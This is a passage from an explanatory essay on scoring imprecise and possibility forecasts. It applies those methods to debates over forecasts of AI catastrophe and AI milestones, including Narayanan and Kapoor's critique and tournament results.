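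Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, scores a forecast by averaging two kinds of error about which bets are worth taking: accepting bets that turn out badly and failing to accept bets that turn out well. A forecaster who gives a probability of "0 to 1" avoids the first kind but makes many errors of the second. The analyst still has to decide how much each kind matters.

### Calibration as fair insurance

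Fröhlich and Williamson also propose a calibration test that can detect forecasts that are too wide. The forecaster insures whoever acts on her forecast, charging a premium equal to the highest expected loss the forecast allows. She is calibrated if she breaks even in the long run in the worst case the process allows.

Suppose the chance of an unpreventable loss of 100 varies between 0.04 and 0.08. An honest forecaster charges 8 and breaks even in the worst case. If she said "0.04 to 0.06", she would charge 6 and could lose 2 per case. If she said "0 to 1", she would charge 100 and always make a large profit, so she would fail the test.

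However, if the government can buy the precaution for 10, a forecast of "0 to 1" leads it to do so. Its cost is then certain, so the forecaster charges exactly 10 and passes without giving the government any information. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the two goals can also conflict, because the forecast with the best score may understate the losses that follow from it.

### Checking a possibility forecast

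Possibility forecasts have a simpler test. Over many cases, the true value should have a degree of at most 0.1 in no more than 10% of them, a degree of at most 0.2 in no more than 20%, and so on:

share of cases in which degree(true value) ≤ α is at most α, for every α from 0 to 1

Imagine two forecasters who each give 100 possibility distributions for how long various projects will take.

| Degree of the true duration | Cases allowed | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
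|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| At most 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 27 |
| At most 0.5 | 50 | 41 | 49 |

The first forecaster passes. The second does well with her narrow ranges, but her wide ones miss too often, so she underestimates how far a project can depart from her expectations.

Ryan Martin calls this property validity. His statistical methods guarantee it if the model of the data is correct, but a person's judgments need a track record to show that they have it. Validity also limits confident mistakes, since a valid forecaster gives a false statement a necessity of 0.9 or more in at most 10% of cases.

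Testing a forecaster this way requires a fairly long record. If each true value has exactly a 10% chance of getting a degree of possibility of at most 0.1, and the cases are independent, two or more such misses will occur in 10 forecasts 26% of the time. Twenty or more will occur in 100 forecasts only about 0.2% of the time, so 20 misses in 100 are strong evidence against a forecaster. A forecaster who gives every value a degree of 1 always passes, so an analyst should also compare how narrow the ranges are.

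### Does precision improve accuracy?

The best evidence for precise forecasts comes from geopolitics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from a large forecasting tournament. They rounded the probabilities into bands that match common verbal expressions, including those recommended for intelligence analysts, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

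A simple calculation shows how large such a loss might be. If a forecaster's probability p is correct and an analyst rounds it to q, the expected Brier penalty rises by (p − q)². For an ideal forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding to the middle of seven equal bands would raise the average penalty by 1%. With three bands the increase would be 6%, and with two it would be 13%. (These are figures for an imaginary forecaster, not results from the tournament.)

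Rounding a forecast of 0.63 to 0.5 discards information the forecaster had, whereas a forecaster who gives an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 may not know anything more precise. The study shows that the tournament's forecasters knew more than the rounded figures conveyed, so they would have been wrong to use vague words instead. It can't show whether the same is true of people who forecast an AI catastrophe, because that would require many similar questions with known answers.

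### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. She can derive the probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI progress and governance. Or she can point to her record on other questions.

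They doubt that a track record would help. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

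These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen swamps the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. On those questions, the second forecaster's Brier penalty is higher by 0.000033 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00058. The number of such questions needed is roughly

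(1.645 × 0.00058 / 0.000033)² ≈ 800

The logarithmic score needs about 1,100 questions. A tournament of only rare events could therefore detect the habit with around 1,000 questions, while one with the original mix would need around 100,000. The lack of comparable events is a much stronger objection than the number of questions needed, since someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or coups may have no special skill at forecasting AI.

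Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that proper scores assume a single true belief. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability gets the best expected score by reporting its mean. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the mean is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one. Someone who reads "0.5%" can't tell that she thought the risk was as likely to be negligible as to be 1 in 100.

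In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

Forecasters reply that policymakers will rely on some estimate anyway, and that a word such as "negligible" only hides it. People interpret such words very differently, while numbers show how much they disagree and whether they are changing their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Forecasters also argue that studying extinction is valuable partly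 because it can identify warning signs, which people can forecast and check.

This is a good reason to use numbers instead of vague words, but intervals are numerical too. A forecaster can say "0.1% to 10%", revise either end as evidence arrives, and give a narrower range for a warning sign she understands better.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. This is close to asking for a robust conclusion, but they require a benefit only at the low end of the range. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader adds that uncertainty about the risk makes it hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase the risk.

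### AI forecasts with known outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones are frequent enough to measure forecasters' skill, but they warn that the questions are often too narrow to matter. They agreed with Metaculus forecasters who gave "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 a 96% chance, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

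Some well-known milestone forecasts have been poor. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters expected 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%.

The participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the forecasting specialists had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier penalties for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

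Two mistakes in the same direction on related questions are weak evidence about forecasters in general, and they don't show that estimates of catastrophic risk are too low. Faster progress could make a catastrophe more likely, but the risk also depends on whether people can control the systems. The mistakes do suggest that forecasters should be cautious about assigning a low degree of possibility to rapid progress. Milestones are common enough to test this. Comparing 100 possibility forecasts of benchmark scores with the actual results would show whether the forecast ranges were too narrow.
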